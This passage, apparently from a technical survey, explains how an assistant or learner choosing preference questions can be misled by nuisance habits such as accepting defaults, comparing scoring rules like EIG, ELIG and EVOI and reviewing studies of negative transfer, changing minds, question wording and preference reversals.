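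Each model had three cases, with no threat, a mild threat and an extreme threat, and each case had 200 simulated experiments. In the mild case, Dθ* was larger than D, so r* was negative. In the extreme case, the person's answers also fitted their true preference worse than they fitted the possible preferences on average.

The greedy learner moved away from the truth in the threatening cases, especially the extreme ones. Switching to ELIG generally helped, and in the extreme cases the oracle was consistently harmed less than the greedy learner. The oracle was still harmed somewhat, even though it asked about the nuisance parameter at exactly the right times, because it had to learn the parameter's value from a limited number of noisy responses.

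Each case also simulates only one person. The 200 experiments differ in that person's random answers, not in their preferences or habits. Sloman and colleagues chose the person for the extreme preference case by drawing 10,000 people from the learner's prior and taking the one with the worst r*. That person's ψ was −3.18, and under the learner's prior only about one person in 700 has a value that far from zero. The simulations show that switching can help when the threat is severe, but they can't be used to estimate how much it would help across a population.

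No real learner could follow the oracle's rule, because the rule requires r*, and a learner that knew enough to calculate r* would have no reason to ask anything. A real learner would have to detect the threat from the answers, and the ticked screen shows no sign of it.

### Scoring everything at once

The simplest alternative is to maximise EIG, which counts information about preferences and habits together. Borth proposed this in 1975 for experiments that must identify both the right model and its parameters.

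It works well in the settings example. The assistant first shows the ticked screen, which has a higher EIG than the control question. If the user answers "convenience", the assistant has little reason to suspect a default-taker and shows another ticked screen. If the user leaves "privacy" ticked, the control question now has an EIG of 0.311 and a second ticked screen only 0.132, so the assistant asks the control question about the duplicates.

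Under this policy, the assistant asks the control question only after a suspicious answer, so it gets nearly all of that question's protection while giving up very little information about the preference. With two questions, the policy reduces the loss for a default-taker who values convenience from 1.381 nats to 0.230. It yields an average of 0.388 nats about the preference, compared with 0.392 from two ticked screens.

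But this depends on how common the assistant thinks default-takers are. If it assumed one user in a hundred instead of one in ten, then after the first "privacy" answer a second ticked screen would score 0.145 and the control question 0.047. The assistant would therefore show the ticked screen twice, as a learner that maximises ETIG would. The default-taker who values convenience would then suffer a loss of 2.78 nats, twice as much as before. EIG therefore doesn't lead the assistant to the control question when it underestimates how common default-taking is, which is when it needs that question most.

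In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman and colleagues tested Borth's score with a program that had to work out whether a simulated participant's memory faded along a power-law or an exponential curve. The program's prior for the curve's parameters was wrong in every experiment. The researchers had hoped that Borth's score would balance the two aims without anyone having to set a schedule, but it had no consistent advantage over scoring only information about the type of curve.

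Those experiments also included a fixed list of ten delays between learning and recall, each used ten times in random order. When the priors were misleading, this list did better than choosing delays by expected information about the curve. Sloman and colleagues suggest that testing delays that look uninformative can let the program correct its parameter estimates before it settles on a curve. If that is right, part of the benefit came from questions that the program would not have chosen.

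EIG can also overvalue questions whose answers give the learner no protection. Suppose the assistant doesn't know which of four text sizes the user reads most easily, and considers all four equally likely. A question about text size that people always answer correctly has an EIG of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The assistant would therefore ask it first, even though text size has no effect on how anyone answers the privacy question.

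### Taking turns

The learner could also alternate, choosing one question by ETIG and the next by ELIG. ELIG suits protective questions because knowing more about ψ for people with the true preference reduces Dθ*. The learner doesn't know the true preference, so it has to average over all preferences.

With two questions in the settings example, alternating always produces one ticked screen and one control question. Their order doesn't matter, because Bayes' rule gives the same final probabilities either way. As the table above shows, the loss is only 0.206 nats for the user most at risk, and the average gain is 0.320 nats.

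Unlike EIG, this policy still protects the user when the assistant thinks default-takers are rare. If the assistant assumes that one person in a hundred takes the default, the loss is 0.84 nats, compared with 2.78 for two ticked screens. The control question still has the highest ELIG under that assumption, so the assistant asks it without needing to suspect that the user is a default-taker.

The drawback is that the schedule ignores what the assistant has already learned. If a user turns the duplicates off, the probability that they are a default-taker drops to 0.006, and further control questions are almost useless. A strict alternation would still use every other question to ask about habits.

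Some psychologists have accepted a greater burden than that. Sloman and colleagues report that Cavagnaro and colleagues, in a 2016 study of how people value delayed rewards, used three quarters of each experiment to estimate the participant's parameters and only the remaining quarter to choose between models. Participants had to complete 80 trials, so about 60 went to estimating what were nuisance parameters for the final question. Few users would complete that many trials to configure a device, and Sloman and colleagues point out that doing so could be impossible if each trial were an unpleasant medical test.

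### Switching on a warning sign

A better rule would ask about habits only when they threaten to mislead the learner. The oracle does this using knowledge nobody has, so a practical rule needs a warning sign that the learner can compute. The draft suggests that the learner could draw imaginary people from its own prior, calculate r* for each, and count how many the next question would harm.

In the settings example, this count is a poor trigger. Before any question, the ticked screen harms 5% of the assistant's imaginary users. If the real user then keeps the duplicate notifications, the figure rises to 34%, because the assistant now thinks the user is much more likely to be a default-taker who values convenience. Under a rule that switched at 10%, the assistant would skip the control question at the start, when that question could help most, and begin asking about habits after it had mostly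 learned them. Weighting each case by the size of the loss doesn't help much, since the expected loss from harmful cases is 0.050 nats before the control question and 0.047 after it.

The count also depends on what the learner assumes about ψ. If the assistant believed that nobody accepted defaults, it would count no imaginary users as at risk and would never switch.

Sloman and colleagues suggest borrowing upper confidence bound sampling from research on exploration. The learner adds a bonus to each question's expected score according to how much the result could vary. The bonus shrinks as uncertainty does, so the learner gradually moves from exploring to using what it knows. They leave testing to future work. The simplest version, which bases the bonus on information about the target, would not lead the learner to ask the control question either. The assistant's probabilities for privacy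 and convenience stay the same whatever the user answers, so the result doesn't vary and the question gets no bonus.

Later work has looked further ahead but has not tested a switching rule. The network trained by Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu learned to adapt its doses to a nuisance parameter without being programmed to, so such a network might also learn to ask protective questions. But it learns what works best on average across the cases its designers assumed. Given two questions in the settings example, even a perfectly trained network would show the ticked screen twice.

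*Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) covers choosing a few measurements, or combinations of them, from a larger set. It also averages over the nuisance parameter, and seeks observations that are informative about the target "regardless of the auxiliary parameter". In the draft, Sloman and colleagues described the dilemma as an open problem. There still seems to be no published comparison of switching rules that a learner could use without already knowing what the person wants.

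## How can learning about a person make the task go worse?

Someone configuring a device sees only the settings the assistant chooses, not its probabilities. If those settings are worse than the ones it would have chosen without asking, the question did harm, even if the assistant now knows more about what the user values. An answer can also lead to better settings while making the assistant's beliefs worse.

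### What counts as negative transfer

Researchers call it negative transfer when learning from other data makes a program worse at its task. The term comes from transfer learning, where a program uses data from one task, the source, to do better at another, the target. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) says it occurs when knowledge from a less related source hurts performance on the target. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same definition and reviews about fifty methods for dealing with it. In preference elicitation, the source is the interview and the target is the downstream task.

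This definition of negative transfer compares results with and without the source data. The harm can have any cause, and the program need not use probabilities. Negative interference is narrower, because it requires that an answer lower the learner's probability for the true preference and that nuisance parameters cause the drop.

Sloman and colleagues give a Bayesian definition of negative transfer in their paper on transfer learning with unknown sources. In their example, a program uses the records of earlier patients to predict how well a treatment will work for a new one. The treatment has the same effect everywhere, but clinics differ in quality and patients differ in how faithfully they follow the treatment. The old records help only if they reveal the shared effect, so Sloman and colleagues say that negative transfer occurs when the log probability of the true shared effect does not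 rise on average. That average change is r*, with the shared effect in place of the preference.

The paper's definition of negative transfer is slightly broader than negative interference, because it includes a change of exactly zero. The control question about duplicate notifications would count as negative transfer, since it leaves the assistant's probabilities for privacy and convenience unchanged. The definition also covers only beliefs, although the paper's abstract describes negative transfer as performing worse on the target data.

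Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, study sensors that detect damage in structures such as bridges and aircraft. Engineers may have labelled data from one structure but not from another. They define the expected value of information transfer as the expected utility of decisions made using data from the first structure, minus the expected utility of decisions made without it. They expect negative transfer when this value is below zero.

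Their case study uses eight laboratory models of aircraft. A correct prediction is worth 5 points, a false alarm −10, missed damage −50, and damage reported in the wrong place −5. With these values, a program that is right 80% of the time and otherwise raises false alarms averages 2 points per prediction. One that is right 90% of the time and otherwise misses damage averages −0.5. Borrowed data could therefore raise accuracy from 80% to 90% and still make the decisions worse.

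The value of information transfer is also a forecast, while r* describes what real answers do to the learner's beliefs. Hughes and colleagues predicted the success of each transfer from the physical similarity of the two aircraft. When they weighted shape, scale, stiffness and density equally, similarity was almost unrelated to accuracy. They then chose the weights that maximized the correlation, which gave shape and stiffness no weight. They fitted these weights to the same 56 transfers they were trying to explain, so we don't know how well the forecast would work for a ninth aircraft.

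### What a question is worth

The expected value of information (EVOI) applies the same kind of subtraction to a single question. In the notation used here, the formula given by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, is

EVOI(x) = Σ p(y | x) V(y) − V₀, summed over the answers y

V₀ is the expected utility of the best decision the learner can make now, and V(y) is the expected utility of the best decision after answer y. Chajewska and colleagues' program for prenatal testing chose its questions this way.

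In the settings example, suppose the right setting is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. The assistant can also choose neither and have the device ask for permission every time an app wants data. This is a nuisance but never badly wrong, so it is worth 0.8 to everyone. Before the assistant asks any question, privacy and convenience each have an expected value of 0.5, so it chooses to have the device ask every time, and V₀ is 0.8.

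If the assistant first shows the ticked screen, it will be 83% sure of the user's preference after "privacy" and 90% sure after "convenience". Both figures are above 0.8, so in either case it applies the setting the user chose. The expected value, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, is 0.545 × 0.830 + 0.455 × 0.896 = 0.86, and the EVOI is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the plain screen. The control question has an EVOI of zero because neither answer would change the decision.

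I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility, so EVOI can't be negative. Let U(a | y) be the expected utility of decision a after answer y. Then

V₀ = max over a of Σ p(y) U(a | y) ≤ Σ p(y) (max over a of U(a | y))

On the left, the learner has to make the same decision whatever the answer is, while on the right it can choose a different decision for each answer. It could still make that same decision every time, so it can't expect to do worse. The two sides are equal only if one decision is best after every answer.

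The idea is older than Good's proof. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in an article Hosiasson published in 1931, and adds that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note. Graves, in *Discussion* (online 2022), credits L. J. Savage with a proof too, and extends the result to uncertain evidence, which would cover an assistant that isn't sure it heard a spoken answer correctly.

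The proof works only if asking the question takes no time, money or effort and doesn't change what the decisions are worth, and if the learner updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best decision. The learner must also have a single probability for each possibility. A designer who doesn't know how many users accept defaults might prefer to give the assistant a range, such as 10% to 40%. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for such ranges, called imprecise probabilities, under plausible rules for making decisions with them.

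Both sides of the inequality use the learner's own probabilities. If those are correct, asking does no harm on average, though it can still harm particular people. If they are wrong, the learner still expects to benefit from the question, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When better beliefs lead to worse service

The table shows what the ticked screen really does for each kind of user.

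| Kind of user | Share assumed | Value without the question | Value after the ticked screen | r* (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values privacy, attentive | 45% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.300 |
| Values privacy, default-taker | 5% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.403 |
| Values convenience, attentive | 45% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.417 |
| Values convenience, default-taker | 5% | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.997 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.293 |

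A user who tends to accept defaults and values convenience gets the right setting only if they untick the box, which they rarely do. Asking the question leaves this user 0.75 worse off and an attentive user only 0.10 better off.

The average gain of 0.06 depends on the assistant's belief that one user in ten is a default-taker being correct. Suppose the true share is f, split equally between the two preferences. Attentive users average 0.9 and default-takers average 0.5, so the overall average is 0.9 − 0.4f, which falls below 0.8 when f is above 25%. But average r* stays positive until f reaches about 55%.

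| True share of default-takers | Average r* (nats) | Average value after the ticked screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.293 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.194 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.096 | 0.74 |
| 65% | −0.068 | 0.64 |
| 75% | −0.133 | 0.60 |
| 90% | −0.231 | 0.54 |

Between 25% and 55%, the assistant's beliefs about its users improve on average, but it serves them worse. Researchers who checked only r* would conclude that the question helps.

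The order reverses if permission requests are more annoying, for example if the ask-every-time option is worth only 0.6. The assistant still acts on both answers, so the last column stays the same, but service now gets worse only when f is above 75%. Between 55% and 75%, the answers on average move the assistant away from the truth, yet users are better off because it no longer asks permission every time. We can't use r* to tell these cases apart because it does not depend on the value of the alternative.

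An assistant that knew the true share of default-takers, 40%, would not do this harm on average. It would be only 68% sure after the answer "privacy", so it would keep the ask-every-time option. It would be 87.5% sure after "convenience", so it would apply that setting. Its users would average 0.824, compared with 0.80 if it asked nothing and 0.74 if it believed the share was 10%. Whether the question helps or harms users therefore depends only on what the assistant assumes about defaults.

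The assistant can also learn more about a user and serve them worse, or be misled about a user and serve them better. Suppose the ask-every-time option is worth 0.85, and the assistant again assumes that 10% of users are default-takers. The answer "privacy" leaves it 83% sure, which is no longer enough, so it acts only on the answer "convenience". An attentive user who values privacy can only lose from the question. If they answer correctly, the device still asks every time, and if they slip, they get the wrong setting. Their average falls from 0.85 to 0.765, even though their r* is 0.300. A default-taker who values convenience rises slightly, to 0.858, despite an r* of −0.997, because the assistant never acts on the misleading answer.

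### Choosing questions by their effect on recommendations

If the task is what matters, it seems natural to choose questions by EVOI. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues argue for this in recommender systems in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), because often only a small part of what a system could learn affects its recommendation. Once it is clear that someone doesn't want a horror film, there is little point in finding out exactly how much they dislike horror.

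EVOI takes a lot of computation, however. A catalogue of a million books contains about 500 billion pairs to compare, and for each pair the program has to work out the best recommendation after each possible answer. Vendrov and colleagues avoid this by searching over imaginary items whose features can take any value. The program gradually adjusts the features to raise the EVOI, then replaces each imaginary item with the most similar real one. With a million books and five books per question, this took one to three seconds, compared with nearly 18 for a simpler search.

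Researchers tested several ways of finding questions with a high expected value of information (EVOI) on simulated film viewers. Regret, the difference in utility between the recommended film and the viewer's favourite, started just below 0.3. Most methods needed six pairwise questions to reduce it to 0.03. RandUserTopItem, which shows the favourite films of randomly drawn users, needed only five. The method with the best first question needed nine. EVOI scores only the next question, so maximising it doesn't guarantee the best series of questions.

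Choosing questions by expected value of information avoids questions irrelevant to the decision, but it doesn't correct a wrong model of how people answer. Vendrov and colleagues use two such models. In one, people always pick the item they value most, and in the other, they make logistic errors. Neither model accounts for people who pick whatever is preselected.

Martin and colleagues remove more of these assumptions. Their system learns from records of earlier conversations, which include the questions, the answers and each user's satisfaction with the final recommendation. Neural networks trained on these records predict the next answer and the user's eventual satisfaction. The system calculates EVOI from those predictions, without having to infer what kind of person the user is.

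In the settings example, this could reveal the harm even if nobody had thought of default-takers. Suppose 40% of past users were default-takers, and the way the assistant acts on answers is fixed. Average satisfaction in the records would be 0.74 after the ticked screen and 0.80 without it. The ticked screen's EVOI would then be −0.06, so the system wouldn't show it. Good's theorem doesn't rule out a negative EVOI here because it assumes the learner makes the best decision after each answer, whereas Martin and colleagues treat the recommender as a fixed black box.

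In tests on film and music data, the system asked yes-or-no questions such as "Do you like science fiction movies?" It usually gave better recommendations than a system with an explicit model of the user, and took less time. But the users were simulated, and the records included their exact satisfaction. A real company would have to rely on surveys or substitutes such as how long people keep watching, which may not reflect what they value. The records also came from randomly chosen questions, while those from a working system would cover fewer of the possible questions.

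Without such records, the assistant has little reason under EVOI to prefer a protective question. Suppose the user has left "privacy" ticked, and the assistant can ask one more question before it chooses a setting. If the ask-every-time option is worth 0.8, a second ticked screen has an EVOI of 0.047 and the control question has an EVOI of 0.046. The scores are close because the two questions correct different mistakes, which the assistant estimates are about equally common.

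The second ticked screen helps attentive users who value convenience but made a mistake the first time, raising their average value from 0 to 0.72. The control question helps default-takers who value convenience, raising their average value from 0 to 0.76. If 40% of users were really default-takers, the assistant would still choose the ticked screen, even though the control question would be much better. Among users who had left the box ticked, the control question would raise the average value from 0.68 to 0.83, while a second ticked screen would raise it only to 0.71.

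### Learning only what affects behaviour

A robot's reward function assigns a number to each thing it might do, and many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A learner that tries to identify every parameter may ask about differences that never affect what the robot does. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish only between reward functions that lead to different behaviour. The designer chooses a measure of how closely two reward functions agree, such as whether they rank movements in the same order. The learner then asks the question whose answer is expected to most increase the agreement between two reward functions drawn at random from its posterior.

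Suppose the assistant is setting up a speaker with no display, but its model of the user's preferences still includes the four text sizes from the earlier example. A learner that maximises information about all the preferences would again ask about text size first. Now measure agreement by the probability that two draws from the posterior favour the same privacy setting. This probability is 0.50 after the text-size question, no better than before, and 0.82 after the plain screen. The method of Ellis and colleagues would therefore choose the plain screen.

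Ellis and colleagues tested the method in three experiments, each time learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. One experiment used artificial data. Another used a simulated robot that feeds a patient, with one model of arm for learning and a different one for use. The third used Reddit comments to learn what counts as good writing on a forum about pets, then applied the result to a forum about philosophy. In all three, the learned rewards carried over better than those learned with the approach of Bıyık and colleagues, which chooses questions for their information about every parameter. Ellis and colleagues report an advantage of "up to 85%", a single figure for all three experiments.

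The older method is at a particular disadvantage when the setting changes, because it doesn't consider where the reward will be used. The Reddit comments were real, but the preferences between them were simulated, as were all the answers in the other experiments. About 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward, and the errors followed the standard logistic form. The newer method therefore removes wasted questions but doesn't change the model of how people answer. In the settings example, if the plain screen isn't available, the ticked screen scores 0.76 and the control question 0.50, so the assistant would make the same mistake about default-takers.

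A learner can also infer what someone wants by watching them, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. What it can learn depends on the environment. If a corridor is the only way through a building, watching someone walk down it doesn't show whether they like it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The method compares what the learner would need to know to do well in each environment with what earlier demonstrations have revealed. The next demonstration takes place in the environment where the gap is largest.

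The experiment used sets of 100 random mazes, with the expert rewarded for reaching and waiting at one of three goals. A learner that chose which mazes to see demonstrated did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the other squares.

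Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's error in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available. The proof covers a version of the method that first cycles through all the environments, but in the maze test, choosing environments from the start worked better. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how much the expert demonstrates, because none of the available environments reveals what the learner needs to know. An assistant that can only show screens with a box already ticked has the same problem with people who accept defaults.

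The method also assumes that the expert acts optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who don't, but with an added error that is proportional to how far the expert falls short and that choosing better environments does not remove.

### When each question has a cost

In most of these methods, the program asks questions first and acts later. An assistant that works for someone over months can instead keep choosing between asking and acting on what it already knows. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a simple version of this problem. The program repeatedly chooses among several actions, but it can't predict their results or which results the person would like. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, which is hidden from the program. The program can instead ask the person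 about an action, which subtracts 1 from its reward.

Two common strategies do badly. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking always earns less reward than acting, so it is never the best action, and the program never asks. It sees the results of its actions but never learns which ones the person likes, so it goes on choosing at random. The other strategy explores for a fixed period and then acts on what it has learned. However long the period is, the program may pick the wrong action and then repeat the mistake forever. Asking at regular intervals also does badly, because the program keeps giving up reward to ask questions after it has little left to learn.

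In information-directed sampling, the program calculates how much less reward it expects from each option than from the best action, squares that loss, and divides by the expected information gain. It then chooses the option with the lowest ratio, or a random mixture of two options if that gives a lower one. Suppose the program expects the best action to earn a reward of 0.8, but doesn't know which action that is. It expects the action it would choose now to earn 0.5, which is a loss of 0.3, and to provide 0.005 nats of information. Asking a question has a reward of −1, which is a loss of 1.8, and is expected to provide 0.105 nats. The ratios are 18 for acting and about 31 for asking. If the program asks one time in ten and otherwise acts, its average loss is 0.45 and its average information gain is 0.015 nats, so the ratio is 13.5. No other mixture of the two has a lower ratio, so the program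 uses this one. If a later question would provide only 0.05 nats and nothing else has changed, no mixture has a lower ratio than acting, so the program stops asking.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that the average loss per step under this rule falls towards zero. In their simulations with 16 actions, programs that tried every action and question 100 or 500 times before settling still often missed the best action. The rule avoids both asking forever and stopping too soon. But in their model, the answers depend only on the person's preference and chance. If a habit also affected the answers, the program would accept losses to get misleading information as readily as good information, and it could not detect the problem because it never sees its reward.

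### Whom to ask

When a system serves many people, its designers also have to decide whose preferences to ask about. Developers sometimes save money by having a language model predict how each person would choose between two responses, and the predictions are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October, propose a way to decide which predictions to replace with a person's own answers. The score for each comparison is roughly the product of three factors:

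score ≈ expected error of the prediction × weight given to the person × (u + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here u measures how accurately the training data already represent the person, where 1 is perfect. The parameter ρ controls how much priority goes to people the data represent badly. At ρ = 1, the last factor has no effect. At ρ = −5, that factor is 2.5 times as large for someone with u = 0.7 as for someone with u = 0.9. The designers can also give a chosen group more weight.

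Ding and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personas. They replaced 20% of the predictions with the personas' recorded preferences and trained a language model on the result. Training on recorded preferences alone gave higher average accuracy than training on predictions alone. With double weight for a chosen group and ρ = −5, the method closed 75% to 86% of that gap, while BAL-PM, which selects comparisons for uncertainty and variety, closed 50% to 59%. The gap was small, so the method's advantage over BAL-PM was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

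The choice of weights had a larger effect on who benefited. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas and left ρ at 1, more than a third of the questions went to that tenth. The data represented that group 9 to 10 percentage points more accurately, but average accuracy fell both for all personas and for the worst-represented tenth. Also setting ρ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points and nearly eliminated the loss in the overall average.

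This deals with a problem the other methods ignore, which is that a good average can hide people whom the system serves badly. But the method treats every answer as correct and sets the error for that comparison to zero. If a default-taker who values convenience leaves "privacy" ticked, the method assumes the data now represent them better. When ρ is below 1, it then gives their other comparisons lower priority and is more likely to ask someone else.

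## Which habits of real people break the learner's assumptions?

Accepting defaults is one habit that can make people's answers differ from what they value. People also answer the same question differently on different days or when it is worded differently, and they change their minds partway through an interview. Some have no settled preference until someone asks for one. A designer can describe many, but not all, of these habits with a nuisance parameter.

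Boestler and colleagues observed several of these habits in a 2024 study of kidney allocation. They showed people pairs of patients, described by features such as the years of life each would gain and how many elderly dependents they had, and asked who should get the one available kidney. Participants answered 60 such comparisons a day for ten days. For many of them, the weights they appeared to give the features varied a lot from day to day. On some of the six comparisons that were repeated every day, participants departed from their own usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. They seemed to do so more often when they found the choice difficult.

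### Simulated people who change their minds

Learners that choose their questions usually assume that a person's preferences stay the same during the interview, that the learner's model is of the right kind, and that the answers contain little noise. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who violated each assumption and compared chosen questions with random ones.

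The simulated people compared cases with 3 to 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10. In most of the simulations, a person's utility was a weighted sum of the features, with random weights between −1 and 1. After 5 to 50 comparisons, the researchers checked how often the learner predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 people.

Three learners estimated weights from answers in the same way and differed only in how they chose questions. One chose them at random. Another used the method of Houlsby and colleagues to pick the comparison with the highest information gain from 1,000 random candidates. The third picked the candidate closest to a tie under its current estimate of the weights. When all the assumptions held, the second and third learners beat the random one in every case. The table shows how the information-gain learner did when one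 assumption was false.

| What was different about the simulated people | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed their minds, 5 features | Often ahead again 10 to 20 answers after the change |
| Changed their minds after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Used if-then rules instead of weighted sums | Slightly better with many features, no better or worse with few |
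| Let a few features affect each other's weight | Better |
| Used many features the learner couldn't see | About the same |
| Made random errors after working out their utilities | Better, even with large errors |
| Had weights that varied randomly from question to question | About the same, except when the variation was small |

The size of the change also mattered. Some people narrowed their judgement to one feature, some widened it from one feature to all, and some switched to entirely new weights. Choosing questions did worst after a complete switch. When people merely dropped all but their four most important features, both methods recovered well and stayed ahead of random questions. The learner that looked for near-ties generally recovered more slowly than the one that used information gain, and it lost its advantage when random errors were large.

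In the last two rows of the table, the learner does much worse with varying weights than with random errors, but at least part of that gap may come from the amount of noise rather than its source. The same noise setting, σ, means different things in the two simulations. For random errors, σ is the typical size of the error in the difference between two utilities. For varying weights, that error also depends on how much the two cases differ. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, it is about 4σ for a typical random pair. At σ = 2, the typical error is therefore 2 with random errors and about 8 with varying weights, while with five features the utilities of two random cases typically differ by about 5.

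These results show that the advantage of choosing questions depends on how well the model fits the person. They don't show negative interference, because a learner that does worse than one that asks random questions may still do better than one that asks nothing. No real person answered any of the questions, so we can't learn from them how often people violate the assumptions badly enough to matter. Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both chosen and random comparisons.

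### How old answers shape new questions

Keswani and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the learner building each question on earlier answers. In the settings example, suppose the assistant shows differently worded plain screens, and the user picks the option they value nine times in ten. Two answers of "privacy" leave the assistant 98.8% sure that the user values privacy. If the user then comes to value convenience, the assistant needs five more screens on average to become equally sure of the new preference, compared with 2.5 for a new user. If the change comes after ten screens, "privacy" answers outnumber "convenience" answers by eight on average, and the assistant needs 12.5 more screens.

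Old answers also slow down a learner that asks random questions, but a learner that chooses its questions may stop asking about what has changed. Once the assistant is 98.8% sure, the expected information gain from another plain screen is so low that almost any question on another subject would score higher, and if the stopping rule is in force, the interview has already ended.

In the kidney example, someone may ignore dependents at first. The learner becomes confident that dependents don't matter to this person and moves on to features it is less sure about. If the person later decides that dependents do matter, the learner is unlikely to choose the comparisons that would reveal this, because they have low scores. A learner that picks comparisons at random would still include some of them by chance.

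Early mistakes can have the same effect as a change of mind. One attentive user in a hundred answers both of the first two plain screens wrongly, and the assistant then stops asking, having assigned 98.8% probability to the wrong preference. When there are more features to learn about, an early mistake can also lead the assistant to ask next about distinctions that don't matter to the person.

### Changing the wording

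We usually don't know what a person really values, so it is hard to tell whether a question has distorted their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by teaching people what to value. Their participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle moves around a grid. In the basic version, each move on an ordinary road loses one point, a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

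A person could reasonably judge such a path by its partial return, which is the sum of the points earned along it, or by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. Most systems that learn from comparisons assume people use partial return. Three moves that pick up a coin score −2, and three moves towards the destination without a coin score −3. The first path has the better partial return, but it may have the worse regret if it leads away from the 50 points.

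The researchers tried to make people use one method or the other. In one experiment, they displayed the partial return or the regret of each path. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two and practise using it, then asked for comparisons in the same game. A third experiment repeated the training but took the comparisons from a new game, with a spaceship and different scores. The fourth changed only the question. The table shows how many answers agreed with each method, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

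| What the researchers did | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

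In the wording experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Their answers fitted regret much better than partial return, the usual assumption, even though the game was simple and they had just learned its rules. Asking a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already judged paths that way.

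The wording also affected how well a learner could infer the scoring rules from the answers. The researchers used each set of answers to learn the rules, then checked whether a vehicle following them would play nearly as well as possible. It did so more often with either of the new questions than with the neutral one, provided the learner assumed the way of judging paths that matched the question. This is puzzling for the question about decision-making, which had hardly changed the answers. With only nine people in each group, the improvement may have come from differences between the people.

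The researchers removed 33 of the 60 people recruited for the wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results describe unusually careful participants. The significance tests also treated each person's roughly 50 answers as independent observations. If people answer in a consistent personal style, their answers provide less evidence than the tests assumed.

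The effect of a new wording is also hard to predict. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the game included tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge paths by the points earned and the position reached. The answers became only slightly more consistent with that way of judging, but significantly more consistent with regret, which in a game with chance events is based on the decision rather than its outcome.

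Training had mixed results as well. People trained to use partial return followed it in the original game, but the learner recovered the scoring rules poorly, at least partly because the comparisons lacked pairs that this method needs. In the new game, people trained in regret used it no more than the control group did. They also reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations had tired them.

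### Preferences that reverse

A more basic problem is that people's choices can conflict with the prices they set. Someone who prefers one bet to another should also put a higher price on it. In three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people often did the opposite. One student chose the same bet three times out of three, but each time offered more for the other one. In an interview afterwards, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

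The students in those experiments might have been more careful with more at stake. So Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and the players' own money. Forty-four people, including seven who worked as dealers, completed the game, some more than once.

Players first chose between bets with the same average payoff. In one pair, where both bets were worth 7 chips on average, one gave a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 3, while the other gave a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 and a 9 in 12 chance of losing 21. Later the players saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The dealer's offer was random, and the rules made it best for players to name what they thought the bet was worth.

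Players chose the safer bet 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one. They chose the riskier bet 255 times and priced the safer one higher in only 25 of those cases (about 10%). Random slips would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by the way people set prices. Players start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance of losing, so they overprice bets with a large prize. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

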